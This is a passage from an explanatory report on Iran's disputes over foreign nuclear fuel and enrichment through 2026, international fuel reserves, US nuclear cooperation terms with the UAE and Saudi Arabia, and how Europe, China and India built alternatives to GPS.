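In June 2006 the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany improved the terms, proposing among other things an internationally supervised reserve of up to five years' worth of fuel for Iran. A reserve of that size would outlast many political disputes, so it directly addressed the fear of a cut-off. Iran still would not suspend enrichment. The reserve was only a proposal, and the six governments wanted the suspension before detailed talks began, so a wary government had some reason to hold back.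 Even so, a state worried only about its fuel supply should have shown more interest than Iran did.

Iran accepted Russian fuel for its power station at Bushehr. A German company had begun the station in the 1970s and abandoned it after the revolution, and Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it. Under a contract signed in February 2005, Russia supplies the fuel and takes back the spent fuel, which contains plutonium, another bomb material. The contract did not require Iran to stop enriching uranium. Russia delivered the first fuel in December 2007, after a delay that it blamed on late payments and some Iranians blamed on politics. The station joined the grid in 2011.

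Iran kept installing centrifuges throughout those years, which this report classes as hedging. Its own plant was a poor substitute for the Russian supply. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) cites an inspectors' count of about 6 tonnes of uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent in June 2025. That would run a reactor of Bushehr's size for roughly three months.

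Bushehr shows that Iran objects to the conditions attached to foreign fuel more than to the fuel itself. It is weaker evidence of why Iran objects, because a state that distrusts its suppliers and a state that wants a weapon option would both accept fuel that didn't require them to give up enrichment at home.

### Fuel for the Tehran research reactor, 2009–10

The Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, came from the United States and started up in 1967. It first ran on weapons-grade uranium, and Argentina later converted it to use fuel enriched to 20 per cent. By 2009 the Argentine fuel was running low, and Iran asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, to help it buy more.

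That October the United States, Russia and France offered a swap. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, most of its stock, to Russia for further enrichment. France would then make it into about 120 kilograms of reactor fuel, which Iran would receive roughly a year later. Iran could continue enriching uranium. The Americans wanted to gain time, since the swap would leave Iran with too little uranium for a bomb for a while.

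Iran's negotiators agreed to the fuel swap in principle, but Tehran then backed away. Iran would have had to give up its uranium first and wait a year for fuel from France, which had refused to deliver Eurodif's uranium. It asked instead for a simultaneous exchange on its own soil. Domestic politics also played a part, because rivals of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad attacked the deal as a surrender. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent itself.

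In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to sign the Tehran Declaration. Iran would deposit the same 1,200 kilograms in Turkey, where it would remain Iranian property until the fuel arrived. This time the United States and its partners said no. Iran's stock had grown, so 1,200 kilograms was now only about half of it, and Iran planned to keep enriching to 20 per cent. In June the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions.

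Iran refused the swap in 2009, and the suppliers withheld the fuel in 2010. Iranian leaders mainly remember the 2010 decision. In June 2025 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, said that the Americans "broke their promise and did not provide 20% enriched fuel", according to Iran International's daily news round-up, *Iran-backed militants may be behind Israel-Syria flare-up*.

The declaration is some of the best evidence that Iran's distrust is real and that good terms can reduce it, because Iran agreed to part with uranium once a country it trusted would hold it. The concession was also smaller by then, since Iran would have kept half its stock. Whatever Iran's motives, the failed swap left it with a civilian reason to enrich to 20 per cent, a level that takes nine-tenths of the work needed to make bomb material. By 2012 Iran was loading fuel it had made itself into the reactor.

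Iran accepted tight limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, which capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms. The agreement let Iran keep its centrifuge programme, and Russia supplied more fuel for the research reactor. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although, as Davenport notes, Iran was complying. Iran then went far past the limits and began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021.

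### The regional consortium, 2025

After talks resumed in 2025, the United States proposed a new version of the shared plant. The proposal, which Oman delivered on 31 May, would have created a consortium to enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours. In the meantime, Iran could enrich to 3 per cent above ground, while its underground plants would become "non-operational", according to Axios' *U.S. nuclear deal offer allows Iran to enrich uranium* (2025). Once the consortium was supplying fuel, Iran would have to stop enriching on its own territory, according to Ynet's *Uranium enrichment allowed under nuclear deal US has offered to Iran*.

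This offer was better than those of 2005 and 2006 in one respect, because Iran could have kept its own supply until the replacement was working. After that, though, it would have had no backup.

Khamenei rejected the proposal on 4 June. He called enrichment the backbone of the nuclear programme and said the plan contradicted the nation's belief in self-reliance. Iran International reported that other Iranian officials said they could accept a consortium if the plant were in Iran, possibly on one of its islands in the Gulf. The underlying dispute was over who would control the plant. The partners could stop deliveries from a plant abroad, as France had done, while the Iranian government could take over a plant in Iran and dismiss the foreign staff.

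The Americans also undercut their own offer. Two days after Oman delivered the proposal, Trump wrote that the agreement would not allow any enrichment. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined about a week later. The strikes destroyed most of Iran's working centrifuges, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026).

### The offer of free fuel, February 2026

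American and Iranian negotiators met again in Geneva in February 2026, with Oman mediating. After the war started, American officials disclosed that they had offered Iran free nuclear fuel, but they described the offer in different ways.

| Who described it | What Iran would get | What Iran would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed US officials, 28 February | "free nuclear fuel forever" | enrichment |
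| Steve Witkoff, US envoy, in a television interview | fuel paid for by the United States | all enrichment for ten years |
| Witkoff, to reporters on 3 March | free fuel for its research reactors | its own enrichment programme |
| Karoline Leavitt, White House press secretary, 4 March | fuel, an end to sanctions and a joint civil programme with American investment | its enrichment facilities, permanently |

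Davenport's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (2026) contains the unnamed officials' version. Iran International reports Leavitt's version in *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026) and Witkoff's television remarks in *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on 'inalienable right'* (2026).

The differences matter for judging Iran's answer because a ten-year halt would have interrupted the home programme, while permanent dismantling would have ended it. Iran was proposing a halt of several years, so if the ten-year version is accurate, the sides were closer than Witkoff's "flatly rejected" suggests. The negotiators may also have discussed several versions, which would explain why each official remembered a different one.

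The main source for Iran's reply to the fuel offer is Witkoff, who said the Iranians called it "an assault on our dignity". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has described other parts of the talks. On 20 February he said that the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment and that Iran had not offered to suspend enrichment, according to Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026). In March he complained that the Americans had dismissed Iran's own proposal because they "didn't grasp the technical details", according to ANI's *Iran's no-nuclear-weapons proposal rejected as US didn't grasp technical details* (2026).

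Iran put that proposal forward on 26 February. Officials familiar with it told the Arms Control Association that Iran would pause enrichment for several years and then enrich only enough for a set of planned research reactors. It would not accumulate enriched uranium as gas, the form that centrifuges can enrich further, and it would accept broad inspections. Araghchi said later that Iran had also offered to dilute its 60 per cent uranium. But Iran wanted to enrich to 20 per cent, with up to 30 groups of advanced centrifuges. It based this on a ten-year building plan that Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association considers overambitious. She judges the proposal too weak to prevent a bomb, but describes it as an opening bid.

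The free fuel also had practical problems. American fuel would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block, and there is no sign that Witkoff raised this or explained how the United States would guarantee deliveries. Iran also didn't need much fuel. Its research reactor uses 5 to 7 kilograms a year and had seven or eight years' supply, and Russia was already fuelling Bushehr. Iran would have been giving up a programme it had spent decades and billions of dollars on in exchange for fuel it mostly didn't need.

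Oman's foreign minister said the talks had made "substantial progress", and the two sides agreed to meet again on 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei on the first day.

### Bargaining after the war

After a ceasefire on 8 April, the negotiators argued mostly about how long Iran would stop enriching and what would happen to the uranium it already had. The United States asked for a halt of 20 years and Iran offered five, according to Axios' *U.S. considers $20 billion cash-for-uranium deal with Iran* (2026). By May they were discussing 12 to 15 years, according to Axios' *U.S. and Iran closing in on one-page memo to end war* (2026). The same month Iran offered to send some of its highly enriched uranium to a third country but refused to dismantle its facilities, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US* (2026).

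In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. American officials who read out the draft said it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and waived sanctions without ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The negotiators missed the memorandum's 17 August deadline for a final agreement.

Positions hardened in the autumn. Iran's nuclear chief said in October that the country would neither abandon enrichment nor hand over its uranium, according to Reuters' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium* (2026). Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its uranium stockpile and not resume enrichment. Araghchi said Iran would discuss its 60 per cent uranium but would not send it abroad, and asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later, according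 to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President JD Vance off the negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On 6 December Araghchi said Iran did not trust the United States but had never left the negotiating table, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

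### Distrust or a weapon option?

Witkoff concluded from Iran's refusal of free fuel that it wanted to keep enrichment "for the purpose of weaponizing". Davenport replies that the refusal should have surprised nobody. Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had little reason to believe an American promise after Trump had left the 2015 agreement and bombed Iran during the previous year's talks.

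Davenport is right about this refusal. Suppose Iran would have rejected the February offer nine times in ten if it merely distrusted its suppliers, and always if it wanted a weapon option. Someone who had thought the two motives equally likely should then raise the probability that Iran wanted a weapon option from 50 to about 53 per cent. If the offer had been good enough for a merely distrustful Iran to accept half the time, a refusal would have raised the figure to 67 per cent. A supplier learns more about the other side's motives from a refusal when its offer carries a strong guarantee.

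The rest of Iran's record is better evidence that it wanted the option of a weapon. American intelligence and the IAEA both concluded that Iran ran an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. It secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz and then a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow. Its plants were never large enough to fuel a power station. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level for which the IAEA sees no credible civilian use. If enriched a little further, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs.

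However, the IAEA found no credible evidence of weapons work after 2009. US intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, and their March 2026 assessment gave no sign that it had decided to. These findings are evidence against Iran building a bomb, but they are also roughly what we would expect if Iran wanted only the ability to build one quickly.

A third explanation for the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is bargaining. Iran started making it after the United States had left the 2015 agreement and sabotage had damaged Natanz, and its negotiators have since treated it as something to trade. Witkoff recalled the Iranians telling him without embarrassment that it could make 11 bombs, which could have been a threat or an attempt to get better terms.

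Iran's record fits a desire for the option to build a weapon better than it fits distrust of suppliers alone. Distrust explains why Iran kept asking for plants and exchanges on its own soil, and why it accepted Turkey as a custodian after refusing to ship uranium to Russia. It does not explain the secret sites, or why Iran showed so little interest in the five-year fuel reserve. The two motives also reinforce each other, because a government that expects foreigners to break their promises has more reason to want the option of a weapon.

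Better evidence of a state's motives would come from steps that are easy for a state that only distrusts its suppliers but hard to accept for one that wants a weapon option. One is to turn enriched uranium into reactor fuel promptly instead of storing it as gas, since fuel is much harder to enrich further. Another is to tie the number of centrifuges to reactors that already exist. Iran's February proposal included the first step but fell short on the second. An independent fuel reserve would be another test if a supplier filled it before asking Iran to give anything up. The international fuel bank described in the next section comes closest to this.

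The wars have made these tests harder to interpret. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, which could be because it is hiding something or because it fears that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. Because it was attacked twice during negotiations, it may now want the option to build a weapon even if it did not before.

One test of Iran's motives is already under way. In November 2026 the IAEA reported "regular vehicular activity" around the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran is believed to be storing uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, and asked to count the material as soon as possible. The complex also contains an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. If Iran lets them in and dilutes the stock in exchange for lasting sanctions relief, the stockpile will look more like a bargaining chip. If the uranium has moved to the new plant, it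 will be hard to believe that Iran was worried mainly about fuel.

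## International guarantees of nuclear fuel

Iran says it objects to foreign fuel because suppliers break their promises. If that is a state's only objection, a guarantee from somebody other than the supplier should overcome it. From the mid-2000s the United States, Russia and the IAEA each proposed such a guarantee, and Russia and the IAEA later stocked reserves of uranium.

### Tarapur: a thirty-year promise

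Sceptics of foreign fuel usually cite India. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, where General Electric built two reactors. India promised to run the station on American fuel alone, which ruled out a second supplier. Its foreign minister set out these terms in parliament, as recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply* (1981).

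India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur, which international inspectors monitored. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010). In 1978 Congress also barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear sites, exempting those the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear weapon states. India refused these inspections because they would have covered its weapons work.

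The new law applied to the existing contract. American regulators held up shipments, and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter had to fight Congress to deliver two overdue ones. By 1981 the two governments were discussing how to end the agreement. When Indian legislators compared the talks to a funeral procession, the foreign minister replied that "the burial should be decent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord*. American supply ended ten years early (Business India, 1993).

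Americans could argue that India had abused help given for peaceful purposes, and Indians that Washington had rewritten a contract 15 years after signing it. A government considering foreign fuel today has reason to worry that a president's promise does not bind a later Congress, since Carter wanted to deliver the fuel and still had trouble doing so.

Tarapur kept running, though. In 1982 the United States agreed that France could take over the supply, and French fuel arrived the next year. China and Russia later sold India fuel for it too. Business India reports that the United States also embargoed spare parts, a problem no fuel reserve would have solved, and that the station's operators had to cut each reactor's output from 210 to 160 megawatts.

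When India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in 2007, it asked for protection against another fuel cut-off. Washington promised to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to help find other sellers. India kept its own enrichment plant and went back to buying fuel abroad, hedging with a stockpile and several suppliers.

### Three attempts at a guarantee

President George W. Bush's administration announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership in 2006. A few countries with advanced nuclear industries would lease fuel to other countries and take it back after use. In return, the customers would refrain from enriching uranium and from reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium.

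The partnership's offer to most of the world was conditional, and resistance soon led it to soften the condition. The principles that 16 countries signed in 2007 said that members would not give up any rights. South Africa stayed out. Its minerals and energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, objected that exporting uranium only to buy it back refined conflicted with national policy. In 2010 the members turned the partnership into a discussion forum, and it never supplied any fuel.

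Russia and the IAEA instead put uranium in storage.

| | Russian reserve | IAEA bank |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Angarsk, Siberia | Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan |
| Low-enriched uranium | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Stocked by | December 2010 | December 2019 |
| Funding | Russia | donors, about $150 million |
| Owner before release | Russia | IAEA |
| Board vote | 23 for, 8 against, 3 abstentions | 28 for, none against, 6 abstentions |

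The IAEA fuel bank began when the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, if governments gave $100 million more. The United States gave $50 million, the European Union about $32 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010). The total covers about 20 years of operation, NucNet reports.

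A state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted supply to a power station and it cannot get uranium from the market, another government or anywhere else. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to inspection, and the IAEA must find that the state is complying with it. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. Since the Board has already approved the criteria, a hostile government has less chance to block a particular request. The buyer pays the market price.

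Neither Russia nor the IAEA has reported releasing any uranium from its reserve. The reserves may have deterred political cut-offs, but a simpler explanation is that buyers could turn to other sellers, as India did.

### Who the reserves protect

Even if the IAEA bank had existed in 1980, India could not have used it. The bank requires countries to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and India's refusal to do so was why American law stopped its fuel. India still voted for the bank in 2010. By then the Nuclear Suppliers Group had exempted India from its usual rules, so India could buy fuel from several countries.

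Iran's chief delegate to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the agency's nuclear fuel bank "a new problem, creating obstacles and political tensions among member states", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*. Fox News linked the complaint to Iran's exclusion over doubts about its nuclear programme.

The bank would therefore help a state whose supplier cut it off over a trade quarrel or a war elsewhere, but not one cut off over its nuclear conduct. The rule is reasonable, since a bank that supplied suspected weapons programmes would find few donors. But it makes the guarantee weakest for the governments that most distrust their suppliers.

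The bank is also small. The IAEA estimates that 90 tonnes would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or provide three partial refuellings. That would keep the UAE's four large reactors running for less than a year. A manufacturer also has to turn the enriched uranium into rods for a particular type of reactor before it can be used, and neither reserve guarantees that anyone will, as Trend points out. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA relies on transit through Russia or China to move the uranium.

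The Angarsk reserve has a more obvious weakness for a state that distrusts Russia. The IAEA can request a release, but the uranium is on Russian soil and needs a Russian export licence. Russia has promised in advance to grant one, but the state would still depend on Russia keeping that promise.

A better guarantee could still change some decisions. In the payoff model above, a state with no home programme should refuse a conditional offer if it puts the chance of a cut-off above 40 per cent. If a fuel reserve were certain to cover half the loss, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. If the state gave the reserve only a 50 per cent chance of opening when needed, the threshold would be about 53 per cent.

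### Why some states objected

The IAEA's 35-member Board voted first on Russia's fuel bank plan, in November 2009. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against it, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* (2009). When the Board voted on the IAEA's own bank on 3 December 2010, no state opposed it. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan stayed away, according to AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

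Some of the change came from turnover on the Board. A European diplomat quoted in Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* said that strong opponents had left and more sympathetic countries had replaced them. But Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela were on the Board for both votes and went from opposing to abstaining. International ownership may have made them more willing to tolerate the idea, but they still did not support it.

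They were mainly concerned about the right to enrich. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which many developing countries take to include making fuel. Bush had proposed in 2004 that exporters refuse to sell enrichment technology to any state that did not already have a working plant, and the IAEA's then director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, wanted to put enrichment under multinational control. Given these proposals, a fuel reserve looked like the start of a campaign to restrict enrichment, because a state that still wanted to enrich once fuel was guaranteed would have to explain why.

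The bank's founding document included a clause meant to settle this, which stated that members' rights, including the right to build or expand their own fuel production, "shall remain intact". The objectors still had some reason to be wary, because political pressure can make legal rights hard to use, and the same governments that paid for the bank were pressing Iran to stop enriching.

They also objected to a two-tier order. The treaty already separates the five recognised nuclear weapon states from everyone else. Limits on new enrichment plants would also have separated countries that make fuel from countries that must buy it, based on which ones already had plants at the time.

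Some of these states also had a commercial reason to oppose the guarantees. Brazil had opened an enrichment plant in 2006, Argentina was reviving an old one, and South Africa exported uranium and hoped to sell it enriched. A scheme that steered customers towards established suppliers would have made it harder for these three countries to enter the market. Commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation, because Ecuador, Tunisia and Venezuela had no enrichment industry to protect.

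These governments declined to endorse a reserve, but none refused fuel, and Brazil, Argentina and South Africa could apply to the bank like any other state if their supplies failed. In their votes, they objected to a condition that might be imposed later, whereas a state that turns down fuel because it would have to close its enrichment plant is objecting to a condition already attached to the offer. Counting both as rejections of guaranteed fuel would make guarantees look much less welcome than they are.

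### What the UAE got for giving up enrichment

The UAE accepted the condition in full. Its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after the section of American law that requires one, legally binds it not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. American officials call this the "gold standard".

In return the UAE got a nuclear power industry. It hired the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors at Barakah. The Korean design contains substantial American technology, so the project needed American consent, as The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) explains. The UAE also got a clause that lets it reopen the agreement if a neighbour gets better terms from Washington.

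The UAE gave up little that it had wanted, since it had no enrichment plant and had already renounced enrichment in its own policy. It could also limit its dependence without a plant. In 2012 it signed fuel contracts with six companies from several countries, so that no single government could easily stop its reactors.

Few other states have followed. In a 2019 speech Christopher Ford, then the State Department official responsible for these agreements, said that American negotiators had won a binding ban in only two cases. One partner already prohibited enrichment under its own law, and the other had no alternative supplier (Ford, 2019, in *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*). Ford did not name them, but the descriptions fit the UAE and Taiwan. Other partners made political commitments to rely on the fuel market, which are easier to abandon. Vietnam got an agreement in 2014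 without a binding ban, while talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia stalled because the United States insisted on a ban, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

### Saudi Arabia and the weakening of the condition

Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade to give up enrichment as the UAE had, and the United States eventually gave way. The nuclear agreement they signed in July 2026 does not ban enrichment. It requires a two-year joint study, after which the two governments may agree in writing to enrichment of up to 5 per cent. The limit could rise to 20 per cent after a second study, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The agreement also does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared sites.

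In return for keeping the possibility of enriching uranium, Saudi Arabia has agreed to work with a list of suppliers that both the Saudi and American governments approve. This favours American companies and ties Saudi Arabia more closely to one supplier country. The UAE gave up enrichment and spread its purchases across suppliers.

Analysts disagree about how far the agreement leaves open the possibility of Saudi enrichment. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, one scholar argues that the text gives Washington an effective veto, because nothing happens without its consent and the Saudis have promised to work only with the United States. Another worries that inspectors could not examine sites outside the agreement. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that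 Saudi Arabia would be free to enrich alone or with another partner after ten years if the study came out against enrichment. If that report is right, the veto would expire. Two side letters that could settle the question remain confidential.

Fear of a fuel cut-off is a weak explanation for the Saudi position. The kingdom has no power reactors to fuel, and the companies bidding to build its first two come from Russia, China, France and South Korea. Its energy minister has spoken of producing fuel for export, but an international survey classed some of the country's uranium as "severely uneconomic" to mine. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. Equal treatment also matters. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports that the Saudis regard the UAE's renunciation as a voluntary exception that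 must not become the regional rule.

The competing bids also help explain why Washington dropped its condition. Ford had warned in 2019 that if Americans held out for perfect terms, customers would go to suppliers that asked for less. Davenport's organisation doubts that Russia or China would have supplied enrichment technology, since neither has done so and both profit from selling fuel. But they could have sold reactors without asking for a ban, which was enough to weaken the American position.

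Trump has since added the condition that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords. This condition is not in the agreement's text, and Saudi Arabia has not publicly accepted it. Congress received the agreement in August, and it should enter into force later in December unless legislators block it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and could still obstruct the agreement's implementation.

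The United States has also retreated from the condition outside Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 Trump dropped American opposition to enrichment in South Korea. The Saudi terms may also entitle the UAE to reopen its own agreement, and the Arms Control Association expects them to make Iran less willing to accept a long halt. The UAE's promise not to enrich always depended partly on what it expected its neighbours to be allowed to do, so it could now ask for the right to enrich without having lost confidence in its fuel suppliers.

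## Satellite navigation: alternatives to GPS

A country that wants American reactor fuel has to negotiate an agreement and accept inspections, but anyone with a receiver can use GPS free and without permission. Even so, the European Union, China and India have each built an alternative. Russia's alternative, GLONASS, dates from the Cold War.

| System | Work began | First positioning service | Coverage | Cost |
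|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo (EU) | 2002 | 2016 | global | more than €10 billion |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | 2003 in China, 2020 worldwide | global | $9 billion to $10.6 billion planned to 2020 |
| NavIC (India) | 2006 | 2018 | India and about 1,500 km around it | about 14 billion rupees ($300 million) approved in 2006 |

### How GPS works and how its owner can deny it

Each GPS satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver notes how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With a perfect clock it could work out where it was from three satellites. Its clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which distorts every measurement by the same amount:

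measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

A receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. The satellites' clocks have to be extremely accurate, because an error of a millionth of a second puts the measured distance off by 300 metres.

The United States used to exploit this sensitivity by deliberately varying the timing of the civilian signal. This put ordinary receivers out by up to about 100 metres, while military receivers could remove the error. President Bill Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. American policy is never to resume it, and the newest satellites are unable to, according to *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017), a paper for a commission that advises Congress.

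The US military also has encrypted signals, which only receivers with secret keys can use. The United States gives the keys only to allies.

The remaining method is jamming. GPS signals are very weak after travelling 20,000 kilometres, so a transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft can drown them out. Wilson reports that the US military now plans to deny GPS to an adversary region by region. *US to Shut Down GPS in Crisis* (2004) reports that a presidential policy of December 2004 also required the Pentagon to plan for shutting off civilian GPS in certain emergencies.

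A GPS receiver picks up signals but sends none, so the United States doesn't know who is using the service and cannot cut off a single user, as it could with nuclear fuel. It has to disrupt GPS across a whole area, including for its allies there. That makes a cut-off less likely, but an army that relied on GPS would probably lose it just as a war began.

### Europe builds Galileo over American objections

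In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defence, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo, days before EU transport ministers met to decide whether to fund it. He was worried that the signal for Galileo's planned encrypted government service would overlap the M-code, a new encrypted signal for the American military. In a war the United States expected to jam other navigation signals while its own forces kept using the M-code, but it could not jam a European signal on the same frequencies without also jamming the M-code. Wolfowitz wrote that this would make it harder to keep GPS available in a crisis and to deny "similar capabilities" to adversaries, according to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*.

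The technical problem was real, but the European Commission replied that the main American purpose seemed to be to protect a monopoly on secure navigation, according to Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*. The US government encouraged that suspicion in a statement published by its International Information Programs office. It saw "no compelling need" for Galileo because GPS would meet users' needs for the foreseeable future, though it offered to cooperate if Europe went ahead anyway.

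This argument did not address many European leaders' concern about dependence. French leaders did not dispute that GPS worked well, but President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo and other space projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

The transport ministers failed to agree in December, but on 26 March 2002 they released the money for development. Washington kept pressing, and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld raised Galileo with his British counterpart that June, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament. A US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, describes an American delegation lobbying the Italian foreign ministry in July 2003 over the same overlap. The Italian official they met did not think the dispute was ready for senior politicians.

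The two sides settled in June 2004. Europe moved its encrypted signal away from the M-code, and both sides agreed to design their civilian signals so that one receiver could easily use both systems. The agreement left Europe with a service that Washington could not switch off but that the Pentagon could still jam over a battlefield. European Sources Online reported that a security board of member states would make any decision to withdraw Galileo's signals, so countries outside the EU that rely on Galileo depend on that board.

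Galileo cost far more than planned. In 2001 the estimate was €3.4 billion, much of it from private investors. The private consortium collapsed in 2007 and the EU took over the funding. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, and its total cost has since passed €10 billion. That is about €1 a year for each of some 450 million people over two decades, a modest price for protection against losing GPS, especially as the EU also hoped Galileo would bring in business.

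Members of a shared system can lose access too. When Britain left the EU, it lost its right to use Galileo's encrypted service, which British companies had helped to build. The government considered building its own global system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020.

### China pays into Galileo and builds BeiDou

Wilson notes that Chinese officers saw dependence on foreign navigation satellites as a weakness from at least the mid-1980s. They had trouble persuading their own leaders. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) reports that some officials saw no reason to pay for a replacement when GPS was free, and that human spaceflight had priority in the budget. Senior scientists and officers eventually won approval for a small regional system, which came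 into service in 2003 with two satellites and an accuracy of about 20 metres. Users had to transmit a signal to get a position, which was a drawback for soldiers trying to stay hidden.

In October 2003 China also joined Galileo, pledging €200 million. Europe wanted the money and a way into the Chinese market, and China wanted technology and influence. The Europeans excluded China from the encrypted service and from security decisions. After the EU began funding Galileo on its own in 2007, contracts for building the system went to European companies.

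China approved the second generation of BeiDou in 2004, within a year of joining Galileo and before the limits of its role were clear. The dates therefore don't support the idea that China built BeiDou because Europe withheld the sensitive parts of Galileo. China had not been counting on those parts, and was using GPS, investing in Galileo and building its own system at the same time.

China launched the first satellite of the new generation in April 2007 and claimed frequencies that overlapped Galileo's encrypted signal. The EU had the same complaint against China that Wolfowitz had made against the EU, and the dispute remained unresolved for several years.

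China launched the last BeiDou satellite needed for global coverage in June 2020. According to Wilson, China had spent $2.57 billion by 2012 and planned to spend another $6.41 billion to $8.02 billion by 2020. The military purpose came first, and The Diplomat (2020) lists guidance for cruise and ballistic missiles among BeiDou's uses. The commercial purpose grew after 2000, once Clinton's decision had made accurate civilian navigation a large business.

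A state that builds its own satellite navigation service can still depend on foreign parts, as China did with BeiDou. According to Pollpeter and colleagues, the first satellite of BeiDou's second generation reportedly carried only Chinese atomic clocks and had timing problems, so later ones added Swiss clocks.

### India's NavIC and its clocks

India's government approved a regional system in May 2006, according to C3S, an Indian research institute. The system's satellites stay over the Indian Ocean region, so India needs far fewer than the two dozen or more that a global system requires. India launched the first in July 2013. *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network* (Singh, 2018) reports that India had a working service by 2018, about seven years late and over budget, after replacing two satellites.

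NavIC then deteriorated. ThePrint reported that India's science minister told parliament only four of its 11 satellites could provide positions. Four others could only broadcast messages, one was out of service and two had never reached their proper orbits. A receiver needs at least four satellites to calculate a position, so NavIC could no longer provide positions by itself after the atomic clock on one of the four failed in 2026. The armed forces still had receivers that combine foreign signals, according to The Week's *Is NavIC setback a concern for India's national security and defence preparedness?* (2026), but India had lost independent positioning for guided weapons.

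India launched a replacement on 30 October, with an Indian clock alongside imported ones. It entered service on 3 December and brought the number of working satellites back to four, according to IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026). India has two more satellites of the new type to launch, and until it launches them, one more clock failure would put NavIC out of action again.

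### Did the United States deny GPS in 1996 and 1999?

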